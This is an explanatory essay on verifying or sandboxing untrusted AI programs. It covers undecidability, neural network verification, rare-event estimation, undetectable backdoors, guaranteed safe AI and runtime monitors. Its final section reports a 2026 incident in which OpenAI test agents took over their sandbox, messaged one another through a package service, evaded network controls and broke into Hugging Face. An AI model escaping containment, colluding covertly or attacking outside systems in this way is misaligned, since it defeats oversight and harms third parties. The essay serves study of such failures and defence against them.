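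A customer cares whether the check rejects programs they want. Pérez-Acle tried sound methods on all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a very small language. The methods reached a verdict on 98.2 per cent of the programs and were never wrong. A cruder rule, which refused any machine that contained the forbidden action anywhere, passed 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. These machines are far too small to indicate how a check would perform on useful software, but a crude rule does seem to reject a larger share of safe programs as programs grow.

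Builders can also choose a form of program that is easier to judge. Melo and colleagues note that an ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes. If the input has a fixed length, the question is decidable, because an examiner could in principle try every possible input and judge each output. In practice, a prompt of ordinary length allows far too many inputs to try them all.

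Melo and colleagues therefore propose putting a second program, a judge, between the network and the world. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a stock answer that the judge is known to accept. Every output the system returns then satisfies the judge, whatever the network does, and nobody has to understand the weights. The strength of this guarantee depends on how the judge is defined, which they say is the main difficulty. The guarantee also applies only to single outputs. If a programmer puts the network in a loop to make an agent, the agent may never halt, and a series of individually acceptable outputs may add up to something the judge would have rejected. They suggest forcing the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps, which restores decidability but doesn't necessarily make the agent safe.

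Turing's proof assumes unlimited tape, but real computers have finite memory. A machine with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*m* different configurations. If it runs for more than 2^*m* steps without outside input, it must have returned to an earlier configuration and will repeat itself forever. Halting is therefore decidable in principle for every real computer, but this gives examiners almost no practical help. Just 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ configurations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a phone has many billions of bits. Pérez-Acle also proves that an always-correct checker needs roughly as much memory as the largest programs it checks, or more.

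### Checking against a deadline

An examiner may care only about what a program does in its first *T* steps. Running the program in isolation for *T* steps always answers this question. A version of Turing's argument shows that no checker can get the answer much faster for every program by reading the code. Of the results here, this one comes closest to proving that some programs have to be run.

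Suppose a checker D always correctly reports whether a given program halts within a given number of steps *T*. Let P be a program that runs D on P's own text and *T*. (A program can obtain its own text by a standard construction.) P loops forever if D reports that P halts within *T* steps, and halts at once if D reports that it doesn't. If D finishes early enough for P to halt by step *T*, D's report is false in either case. D can be correct only if it runs so long that P can't halt by step *T*, which makes "does not halt within *T* steps" true. D therefore needs roughly *T* steps to decide whether P halts in time.

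Pérez-Acle proves the corresponding result for the forbidden action. The proof applies only to a checker that always answers, and answers correctly, for every program and every deadline. Every such checker takes a long time on some short programs built around it. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how long the checker takes on the average program.

The exact figure behind "something like *T*" depends on how many steps one program needs to simulate another. If the program needs ten steps to simulate each of D's, D has to take at least about a tenth of *T* steps. On the usual idealised computer, which can reach any part of its memory in one step, simulation multiplies the number of steps by a constant in this way. The constant depends on D but not on *T*, so a checker that took only the square root of *T* steps would fail once *T* was large enough. On a machine where simulating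 *t* steps took *t*² steps, the argument would not rule out such a checker.

Even under these conditions, the result only sets a minimum amount of computation for the checker, which might spend its *T* steps on something other than executing the program. In the worst case, therefore, an always-correct check before running cannot take much less computation than running the program in a sandbox for the same period.

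Pérez-Acle built such opponents for eight simple checkers, with deadlines from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program all the way to the deadline was always right. The other seven, including one that simulated the program for half that time and one that searched its text for the forbidden instruction, were wrong about their own opponents at every deadline.

Programs that nobody had designed to cause trouble were much easier to check. Of 2.2 million randomly generated programs, about 1.6 per cent performed the forbidden action, typically within the first six steps, and a test of 128 steps caught every one of them. But an untrusted author could write a program that counts to a billion before performing the action. Even a test of 900 million steps would miss this, although a person reading the code might notice it in seconds.

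### The five-state busy beaver

Some Turing machines with *n* states and two symbols halt when started on a blank tape, and others run forever. In 1962 Tibor Radó posed the busy beaver problem, which is to find the most steps that a halting machine of this kind can take, or the most symbols it can leave on the tape. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps and leaves 4,098 symbols.

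To confirm that a five-state Turing machine halts, one only has to run it until it stops. To prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting, one must also show that every machine still running at that point will never halt. Nearly 17 trillion five-state machines are possible. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote their preprint, researchers believed that about 40 remaining machines would run forever but could not prove it. The journal version still listed the problem as open, and both versions used it to illustrate how hard containment would be.

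In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the fifth Busy Beaver value, confirming that Marxen and Buntrock's machine holds the record. Its paper, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, describes a proof that Coq, a proof checker like Lean, has verified. The proof leaves out machines whose tables only duplicate others and establishes whether each of the remaining machines, about 181 million, halts.

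Running the machines could not by itself show that they never stop, because a machine that has run for a trillion steps might stop at the next one. The collaboration instead found reasons why machines could not stop. Some return to an earlier configuration, and others repeat the same moves while drifting along the tape. For harder cases, the proof describes a set of tape patterns that the machine can never leave and that never lead to a halt. Researchers often ran a machine for a while to find its pattern, then relied on a proof about the pattern to show that the machine would never stop.

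The result also provides a complete test of whether a five-state machine will stop, because any that is still running after 47,176,870 steps will run forever. A modern computer can run that many steps in about a second, but the test is conclusive only because people first proved that this many steps is enough.

Alfonseca and colleagues suggest that if such tiny machines are this hard to judge, an AI with vastly more states must be harder. That is plausible for a checker that must handle every program of a given size, and Radó's work implies that such checkers must become more complex without limit as *n* grows. The argument is less convincing for a single program, because the difficult five-state machines came from a search through every possible table rather than being designed to be understood. A much larger program written to be readable may be easier to judge.

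For six-state machines, the paper gives a record of more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps, set by a machine that Pavel Kropitz found in 2010. Searchers have since surpassed it. No computer could run Kropitz's machine to the end, but people know it halts because they worked out mathematically where its long repetitive stretches lead. No such method has settled whether certain other six-state machines halt, and for some of them the answer depends on unsolved problems in number theory.

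## What can be established without running the design

Programmers routinely check software without running it. They can do this despite Turing's theorem because they let the checker answer "don't know". A static analyser takes the text of a program and a rule, such as "never divide by zero", and tries to prove that no run can break the rule. Suppose a program reads a number between 1 and 10, adds 5, and divides by the result. With one short calculation, the analyser can establish that the divisor lies between 6 and 15 in every possible run, so it is never zero.

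If the program subtracts 5 instead, the divisor lies between −4 and 5, and the analyser warns about a division by zero. The warning is correct, because an input of 5 would cause one. If an earlier line had already rejected 5, the program would be harmless, but an analyser that keeps only the lowest and highest value of each variable would give the same warning because it cannot record the gap. More elaborate analysers remove many such false alarms but need more computing time, and Rice's theorem means that none can remove them all.

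Verifiers usually check programs against basic rules. SV-COMP (2026), an annual competition for software verifiers, separately ranks how well they determine whether a C program can reach a line marked as an error and whether it misuses memory. A buyer can ask for correct use of memory without knowing what the program is for.

### Making the author supply the proof

An analyser has to work out unaided why a program is safe, which is the hard part. Proof-carrying code leaves that part to the program's author. Necula and Lee (1996) designed it in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* for the kernel, the central part of an operating system, which may need to run somebody else's extension without supervising each step.

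1. The kernel's owner publishes a safety policy, for example a list of the memory that an extension may read or change.
2. The author of the extension sends the machine code together with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy.
3. The kernel checks the proof against the code it received, and runs the code only if the proof is valid.

A year later, Necula claimed in *Proof-Carrying Code* that a host can use this method to determine "with certainty" that a program from an untrusted source is safe, without using cryptography or consulting anyone else. As with a Lean proof, the reputation of whoever wrote the program does not matter.

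The user still has to trust the checker. In security engineering, the trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code, including the logic, the safety rule and the checker itself. A careful reader could get through that in a few days, although the count leaves out the processor and operating system the checker runs on.

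This suits an untrusted AI author, since the AI does the laborious work and people run only a small program that they understand. However, "safe" in Necula's claim means only "obeys the published policy". The program that balances the electricity grid could come with a valid proof that it never touches memory outside its own and still open the wrong switch. To get a guarantee about switches, the engineers have to write a rule about them, and the author has to prove that the program obeys it.

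### Putting bounds on a neural network

A neural network uses its weights in only a few kinds of arithmetic, repeated many times, so a verifier can analyse it much like an ordinary program. Given the weights, a range of inputs, and a rule about the outputs, the verifier tries to prove that every input in the range gives an output that obeys the rule.

One common operation is relu, which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number alone. Take a very small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

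relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁).

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound on each value in the network, one operation at a time. The differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each lie between −1 and 1. After relu, each lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2.

The true maximum is 1. The two differences are the same number with opposite signs, so at most one of them can be positive, and the output is the distance between x₁ and x₂. The interval method bounds each difference separately, so it doesn't take this connection into account. Its bound of 2 is sound, because the output never exceeds 2, but it is loose. The method therefore couldn't prove that the output stays below 1.5 and would have to return "unknown", even though the rule holds.

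A better method keeps the connection by replacing relu with a straight line that lies on or above it. For any z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most

(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1,

because the inputs cancel. This happens to give the exact maximum, but on larger networks straight lines leave some slack too.

Another way to tighten the bound is to split the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second relu is zero and the sum is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first relu is zero and the sum is again at most 1, so this network needs only two cases. In general, each relu whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so thirty of them can produce more than a billion. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) notes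 that verifying relu networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

Bounds also get looser as networks get deeper. In one experiment, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals in place of the tighter method inside parts of some networks trained to read handwritten digits. This changed the bounds by less than a ten-millionth in the shallowest network, by about 4 to 6 in one twice as deep, and by 750 or more in one three times as deep. All of these bounds were still sound, but a guarantee that a score lies within 750 of the right range is unlikely to be useful.

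### The networks that verifiers work on

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition gives a fair picture of the field, because its entrants choose their own tools and settings and the organisers run them all. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 3,618 problems on 553 networks.

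The largest network in both the 2025 and 2026 neural network verification competitions (VNN-COMP) was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that its verification problems range from changes to a single pixel to small changes in all 150,528 input values. The network's size does not show how much the tools could prove, because a verifier that runs out of time scores zero. Some other large networks are less demanding, such as a family with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so the input can vary in far fewer directions.

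Vorobyov and Ilyushin fully verified a property of an image classifier from the competition's CIFAR-100 set, whose networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the practical limit for verification at roughly ten million parameters. It reports that on larger networks, verifiers run out of time or give bounds too loose to be useful, and that all contemporary large language models are too large to verify.

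The most common property is local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same label to a particular image and to every image that differs from it by less than a stated amount. Other problems concern physical quantities. In one set, a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component must give values in an expected range for certain sensor readings. In another, a network proposes settings for a power system, and the verifier checks that, for small changes in demand, the settings do not break limits on voltage or the load on each line by more than a tolerance. This check is close to the rule the grid company wanted, and it covers networks of up to 680,000 parameters.

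The competition includes transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, but only small ones. Kaulen and colleagues describe two image classifiers with two or three layers, which their proposers deliberately kept shallow and narrow. The larger has 76,000 parameters, so a language model with ten billion is more than a hundred thousand times its size.

The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten fragments, far too many to try. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes restricting the inputs to a set with a compact formal description, such as all texts that fit a given pattern. That may suit a model that fills in forms, but users of a general chatbot will not keep to a pattern.

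Text also has no obvious equivalent of local robustness. An image classifier should give the same answer after a change too small to see, but adding the word "not" to a request should change a chatbot's answer. The rule people most want for a chatbot concerns the meaning and effects of what it writes, which nobody can express as a range of numbers.

Even a completed proof covers only an idealised network. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an output close to a limit may fall on either side of it depending on the software and the chip. In 2026 the organisers tightened their rules for such cases but accepted that they could not remove the difficulty. The survey of backdoors describes a worse problem, which is that a malicious compiler can insert harmful behaviour when it translates the network into instructions for a particular machine. This happens after the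 proof is complete, so the proof does not cover the network that actually runs.

Over two months, a team at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, write most of the tool that came second in 2026. The tool's counterexamples are easy to confirm, but when it reports that none exists, the user must trust that its code is correct, unless it also supplies a proof that a small, separate program can check.

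### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The network that computed the distance between x₁ and x₂ had only four weights in its first layer, 1 and −1 for one difference and −1 and 1 for the other. A person could see from them what the network computes and give the exact maximum without a bounding method. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to do this for real networks by working out from the weights which algorithm training produced. Much of this research also records a network's internal activity as it runs, which is a form of testing.

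An explanation of this kind is a hypothesis, and it can be right about everything the researcher looked at and still leave out a mechanism that rarely operates. One way around this is to have software turn the discovered algorithm into ordinary code, prove the code safe, and use it in place of the network. If the explanation was incomplete, the code may work less well than the network did, but the proof still holds because the network is no longer in use.

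The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, has the less ambitious aim of estimating how often a network will do something, without necessarily understanding how it does it. The usual method, sampling, is to run the network on many random inputs and count how often the behaviour occurs. This fails for rare events, since a one-in-a-billion event will probably not occur even once in a million runs. A model that millions of people use daily may still produce it, and a change in the inputs could make it common. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

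*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two alternatives to plain sampling on small transformers of one to four layers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, then corrects for the bias the search introduces. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's output scores and uses it to estimate how likely an extreme score is. Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two, and both beat plain sampling. This is somewhat disappointing for anyone hoping to avoid running models, because the better method depends on finding inputs that produce the bad output, and a search could easily miss such an input, for example one that mentions 2032.

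The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Competing with sampling* proposes that researchers try to outperform random sampling at understanding a network's outputs, and calls the belief that this is possible the "matching sampling principle". In 2026, ARC reported in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that it had done so for one kind of multilayer perceptron, a plain network that alternates multiplication by weights with an operation such as relu. The task is to estimate the network's average output when its inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

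The two-input network's average output can be calculated without running the network on any input. If x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from a standard bell curve, x₁ − x₂ also follows a bell curve, with variance 2. A textbook formula gives the average of relu(x₁ − x₂) as 1/√π, or about 0.56, so the average output is 2/√π, or about 1.13. In a deeper network, relu outputs no longer follow a bell curve, so ARC's algorithm starts from the bell curve and tracks the most important departures from it, layer by layer.

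For a network with n units in each layer, running one input takes roughly n² multiplications per layer. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reduce the typical error to ε, so the computation it requires grows as n²/ε². The computation required by ARC's method grows as n/ε², which is smaller by a factor of n. The result holds on average over random weights, for wide enough networks and a certain range of accuracies.

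In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N sampled runs, it sometimes came within 30 per cent of the correct probability for events a hundred times rarer than one in N. Such events would almost certainly not occur in N runs. However, the method often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise it for the hardware.

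All these networks had random weights, as networks do before training, so they could not do anything useful or harmful. Training introduces structure, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects different departures from the bell curve to matter as a result. Its researchers suspect that an estimator for a trained network will need "advice" about which departures to follow, updated at every step of training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* still lists tools for finding this structure and turning it into advice among the missing ingredients. ARC has also offered prizes for better estimators, with $50,000 in the first phase and $100,000 in the second, according to the blogger jamesrahenry.

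Other researchers still use methods that run the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with outputs with probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It breaks a rare event into stages, estimating the chance that a score passes a first threshold, then the chance that it passes a second given that it passed the first, and so on. Nine stages with a one in ten chance each would give a probability of one in a billion, and none would be hard to sample.

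An estimate of the probability of disaster offers less protection than a sound upper bound. The bound may be too high to be useful, but it will not be too low, while an estimate can be wrong in either direction. ARC's guarantee is also an average over randomly drawn weights, and an untrusted author may not have drawn the weights at random.

### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone can trigger with a specially altered input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

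"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results about how well a trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier. One applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which most of the internet already relies on. If they do, an examiner who can query both the original classifier and the altered one, but cannot look inside either, has no efficient way to find even a single input on which they differ.

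The other result holds even when the examiner can see everything, including the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two training methods much simpler than the ones behind current language models, no efficient algorithm can tell a classifier with a backdoor from an honestly trained one. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. Some of these concern high-dimensional lattices, which cryptographers also use to build encryption, and others concern finding a small hidden pattern in random data. Researchers widely believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

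Sound verifiers can still exist, but the result limits what they can certify. Suppose a training method reliably produces robust classifiers, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in them that gives every input a nearby adversarial variant. A sound verifier cannot certify the backdoored classifiers as robust. If it is also efficient, it can certify almost none of the clean ones either, because certifying more would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which by assumption no efficient test can do.

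If inspection fails to find the backdoor, running the classifier in a sandbox would not help the bank find it, because tests also fail to show any difference. A sandbox could still limit the damage after somebody used the key, since that does not depend on detecting the backdoor beforehand.

The theorem is about a trainer who hides something on purpose. If a model picks up bad behavior during ordinary training, no cryptography hides that behavior, and inspection might find it. The theorem is more relevant to an untrusted AI that trains its own successor, because that AI would be in the same position as the company the bank hired.

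Goldwasser and colleagues also looked for defences that do not require finding the backdoor. The customer could demand proof that the company trained the model correctly, using random numbers the customer supplied. This would cost the company considerably more than the training alone, and it works only if the company provides computing power and the customer chooses the method. A backdoor based on signatures can survive a little further training of the finished model. Adding random noise to each input can work if the customer knows roughly how large the triggering changes are, but a company that expects the noise can prepare for it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and others on removing backdoors without detecting them.

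### Guaranteed safe AI

Every sound method described so far needs somebody to state a rule, and a rule about a program's outputs may not capture the effects people care about. To address this, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee about an AI system's effects, made from three parts (*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2024).

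The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming that the world model is correct, the verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least establishes a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not. For the grid controller, the world model would describe power lines, generators and possible changes in demand, and the specification might be that no line ever carries more than its limit.

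The programme's own example of a hard case is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on almost any fact about the world. People also disagree about what counts as harm, and a measurable substitute that works well in normal conditions may stop tracking harm once a powerful system optimises against it. A critic can therefore object that the programme moves the whole difficulty into a specification that nobody can write.

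Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need to formalise what the system should do, so the problem is not unique to theirs. This is a fair answer to supporters of a rival approach, but it does not produce the specification. Their more practical answers are that future AI systems could propose and criticise specifications, that a cautious rule can forbid more than it needs to, and that many useful tasks do not require a general definition of harm. Their example is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

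Dalrymple and colleagues' example of translating an old program into another language is especially good because the old program largely serves as the specification. Wentworth objects that formally describing a large program takes as much work as writing it, but this objection is weaker when the program already exists. Even then, Dalrymple and colleagues admit that defining equivalence between the two versions can be complicated.

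They also consider the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They answer that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. But this shows only that such a model could exist inside an AI, perhaps in a form that people cannot audit. People would have little reason to trust a proof that depends on a model they cannot read.

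Another of their answers is to put the uncertainty into the model. If a person's behaviour is unpredictable, the model can allow for everything the person might do, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe in every case. This method is sound, as the interval bound of 2 was, and it has the same weakness. If the model allows the people around a robot to do anything at all, hardly any useful robot would pass.

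Errors in the model also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe over n steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 37 per cent after ten thousand steps, so a formal proof can provide less assurance over a long period than the word "guaranteed" suggests.

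The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas, with Dalrymple as the first director of the programme. According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the programme originally aimed to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

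The programme has since changed direction. Its new director, Ammann, sets out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Dalrymple as a technical adviser. According to ARIA, the revised programme includes an open-source toolkit that could let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified artefacts much faster than before. People using such an artefact would not have to trust the agents that made it, but they would have to agree with the rule the agents proved. One ARIA team is working on the supply of medicines, where a rule about shortages would need a world model that includes factories, transport and patient demand.

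## What a sandbox can enforce, and where deployed ones have failed

A sandbox only has to control the run in progress, whereas a proof about a program has to cover every possible run. For example, if engineers can't prove that a power grid controller will never order a dangerous switching operation, they can put software between the controller and the switches to block such orders. They don't need to understand the controller's code or predict what it will do. But they do have to state the rule in terms of events the blocking software can recognise, and some of the rules people care about most can't be stated that way.

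### Rules that a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it follows a program step by step and can stop it before its next step. Firewalls are monitors of this kind, as are the parts of an operating system that decide whether a program may open a file. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what it will do later or what it would have done with different input.

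Schneider treats a run as a sequence of steps, which may go on forever. He proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
2. If a partial run breaks the rule, every continuation of that partial run breaks it too.
3. If a run breaks the rule, some finite stretch at its start already breaks it.

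The second condition is needed because the monitor can't wait for the program to correct a violation, since the program might stop first. The third is needed because the monitor has to act at a definite step.

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which have the form "this bad event never happens". Every run that breaks such a rule begins with a bad prefix, a finite sequence of steps after which the rule stays broken whatever the program does next. In symbols, let σ be a run and σ[..i] its first i steps. A rule is a safety property if, for every σ that breaks it, there is some i such that every run that starts with σ[..i] also breaks it.

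One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may send nothing after it has read a file. For one particular file, F, a monitor can enforce this with two states and a small table:

| State | The program reads F | The program sends a message | The program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not read F | Allow, and change state | Allow | Allow |
| Has read F | Allow | Stop the program | Allow |

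Suppose the program sends a greeting, reads another file, reads F, adds two numbers, and then tries to send their sum. The monitor allows the greeting, sets a bit when the program reads F, and stops the program before it sends the sum. Those five steps are the bad prefix. The monitor needs no memory beyond that one bit, and it works equally well on a ten-line script and on an AI system whose weights nobody can interpret.

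The sum may have nothing to do with F, in which case the monitor has stopped a harmless program. The owner of F probably wanted a different rule, that the program should not reveal what F contains. But a program that sends the number 7 reveals something about F only if it would have sent something else had F's contents been different. A monitor observes only one run and can't make that comparison, so its designer has to enforce a stricter rule that will also stop some harmless programs.

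A monitor also can't enforce a rule that the program must eventually answer every request. However long the wait, the program might still answer at the next step, so there is no bad prefix. Adding a ten-second deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't keep the deadline from passing. These monitors can therefore enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. Monitors that can also insert or suppress steps can enforce somewhat more.

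The guarantee also depends on how the designer connects the table to a real computer. The program must be unable to alter the monitor, and the monitor must receive every relevant event. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obvious and others "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. If the definition omits one, the program can use it to send messages the table forbids, even if the monitor enforces the table perfectly.

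### Why "cause no harm" is not such a rule

Enforcing a rule while a program runs avoids the difficulty that Turing's theorem creates for checking the program in advance. A monitor doesn't have to predict whether HaltHarm, the program in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof, will reach its harmful second line. It can let the first line run indefinitely and stop the program if it reaches the second.

In both examples the harmful step is easy to recognise because it has a name in the proof. Outside a proof, harm is rarely an event inside the computer. When a program uploads a software package to a public registry, the network traffic is much the same whether the package is useful or malicious. The harm, if any, comes later, on the machine of somebody who installs the package, and stopping the program that uploaded it doesn't help by then.

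The same messages can also be harmless or harmful depending on which system receives them. An attack that is an exercise on a practice server would be a crime on a company's server. A monitor that receives only the messages can't distinguish the two cases unless someone specifies which addresses belong to practice servers.

Operators therefore replace "cause no harm" with a rule that a monitor can check, such as "open no connection except to the addresses on this list". This rule blocks many harmless downloads, and a message to a permitted address can still do damage. The protection it gives depends on what the program can do through the permitted connections, and a more capable program may be able to do more.

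### What each kind of barrier relies on

Engineers have several ways to separate an untrusted program from everything else, each with its own trusted computing base.

| Barrier | How it separates the program | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The operating system gives the program its own memory and makes it ask for files and connections | The kernel, the processor's memory protection and the permission settings |
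| Container | The kernel also gives a group of programs its own view of the files and the network | The same kernel, plus the container software and its settings |
| Virtual machine | A program known as a hypervisor imitates a whole computer, which runs its own kernel | The hypervisor, the imitated devices, the processor and usually the kernel of the host machine |
| Separate computer | The program shares no processor or memory with anything valuable | The firmware, any remote-management functions and the equipment that links the computer to others |
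| No network | No cable or radio connects the computer to anything else | The inspection that confirmed this, and the people and devices that carry data in and out |

Moving a program from a process to a container changes what it can find and request, but adds little protection against kernel flaws, because all containers on a machine share one kernel. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code. Any one machine uses only part of it, but that is still far more code to rely on than the proof checker's trusted code, which is under 2,700 lines.

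A virtual machine is stronger in this respect, because an attacker who controls the kernel inside it still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or an emulated device to reach the host. A micro-VM is a virtual machine that omits most emulated devices, leaving less code to attack.

The last row of the table describes the sealed machine of the early debates, which current tests of AI models rarely use. A large model usually runs on the developer's ordinary servers, and the sandbox encloses only the computer where the model's commands run. At least one connection therefore has to stay open to carry the commands in and the results back. Many tasks also require the model to install software, and somebody has to decide where that software comes from.

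Operators can combine barriers, for example by putting a virtual machine behind a firewall. If each barrier fails in one case in a hundred, and the failures are independent, both will fail in one case in ten thousand. But if both rely on the same software, one flaw in it can defeat them together, and the second barrier adds almost no protection.

### The conditions behind the guarantee

A sandbox guarantees that a program will not break the intended rule, provided that the trusted computing base works correctly and the settings match what the operators intended. If that rule also covers the danger, the program can't cause the harm people were worried about.

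In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during tests. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps by running commands and using other tools. All three were measuring how well models could attack computers, and had switched off filters that would normally block such behaviour. The failures were otherwise quite different, and each corresponds fairly closely to a different condition of the guarantee.

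### A barrier that agents defeated

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI intended each run to have its own container, with no direct connection to the internet. Because agents often need to install software, the containers could fetch packages from an internal service that could reach the internet. The arrangement relied on agents being able to get only packages from the service.

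That was wrong. Agents used the service to leave messages for one another and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They then broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July.

The package service was part of the sandbox's trusted computing base, whether or not anybody had listed it. In Schneider's terms, the definition of "send" left out a way of sending. The settings were at fault as well as the software. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had given the agents shared credentials for the service, and that the first messages required only those credentials and no software flaw.

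On 9 July, two agents independently took control of the virtual machine that held their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls worked as designed and blocked it, but the agent got around them through the package service, which was less protected. On 19 July, agents escaped from a container through a recently published flaw in the underlying Linux kernel, which every container on a machine depends on.

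OpenAI staff had several chances to stop this. In late May, more than six weeks before the breach, one team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the package service crashed, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter access, and let the evaluations resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early the next day. The leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

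Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and it connected them with the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the missed warnings. The public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's own investigation for information about them, and the security firm CrowdStrike checked that investigation's key findings. OpenAI also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an analysis. But it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warning signs in May and June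 and the six days during which agents went on to attack OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI removed the package service from this environment and required all workloads there to run in micro-VMs, at first with no outbound connections. It now surrounds high-risk workloads with two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and another in the wider cluster of machines. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. These changes are sensible, particularly the last, because agents could otherwise use those services to get around any number of network controls.

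The company also changed how it monitors its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that examine a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol undergo reinforcement learning or evaluations that involve tools. It estimates that the monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. While it made some of these changes, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

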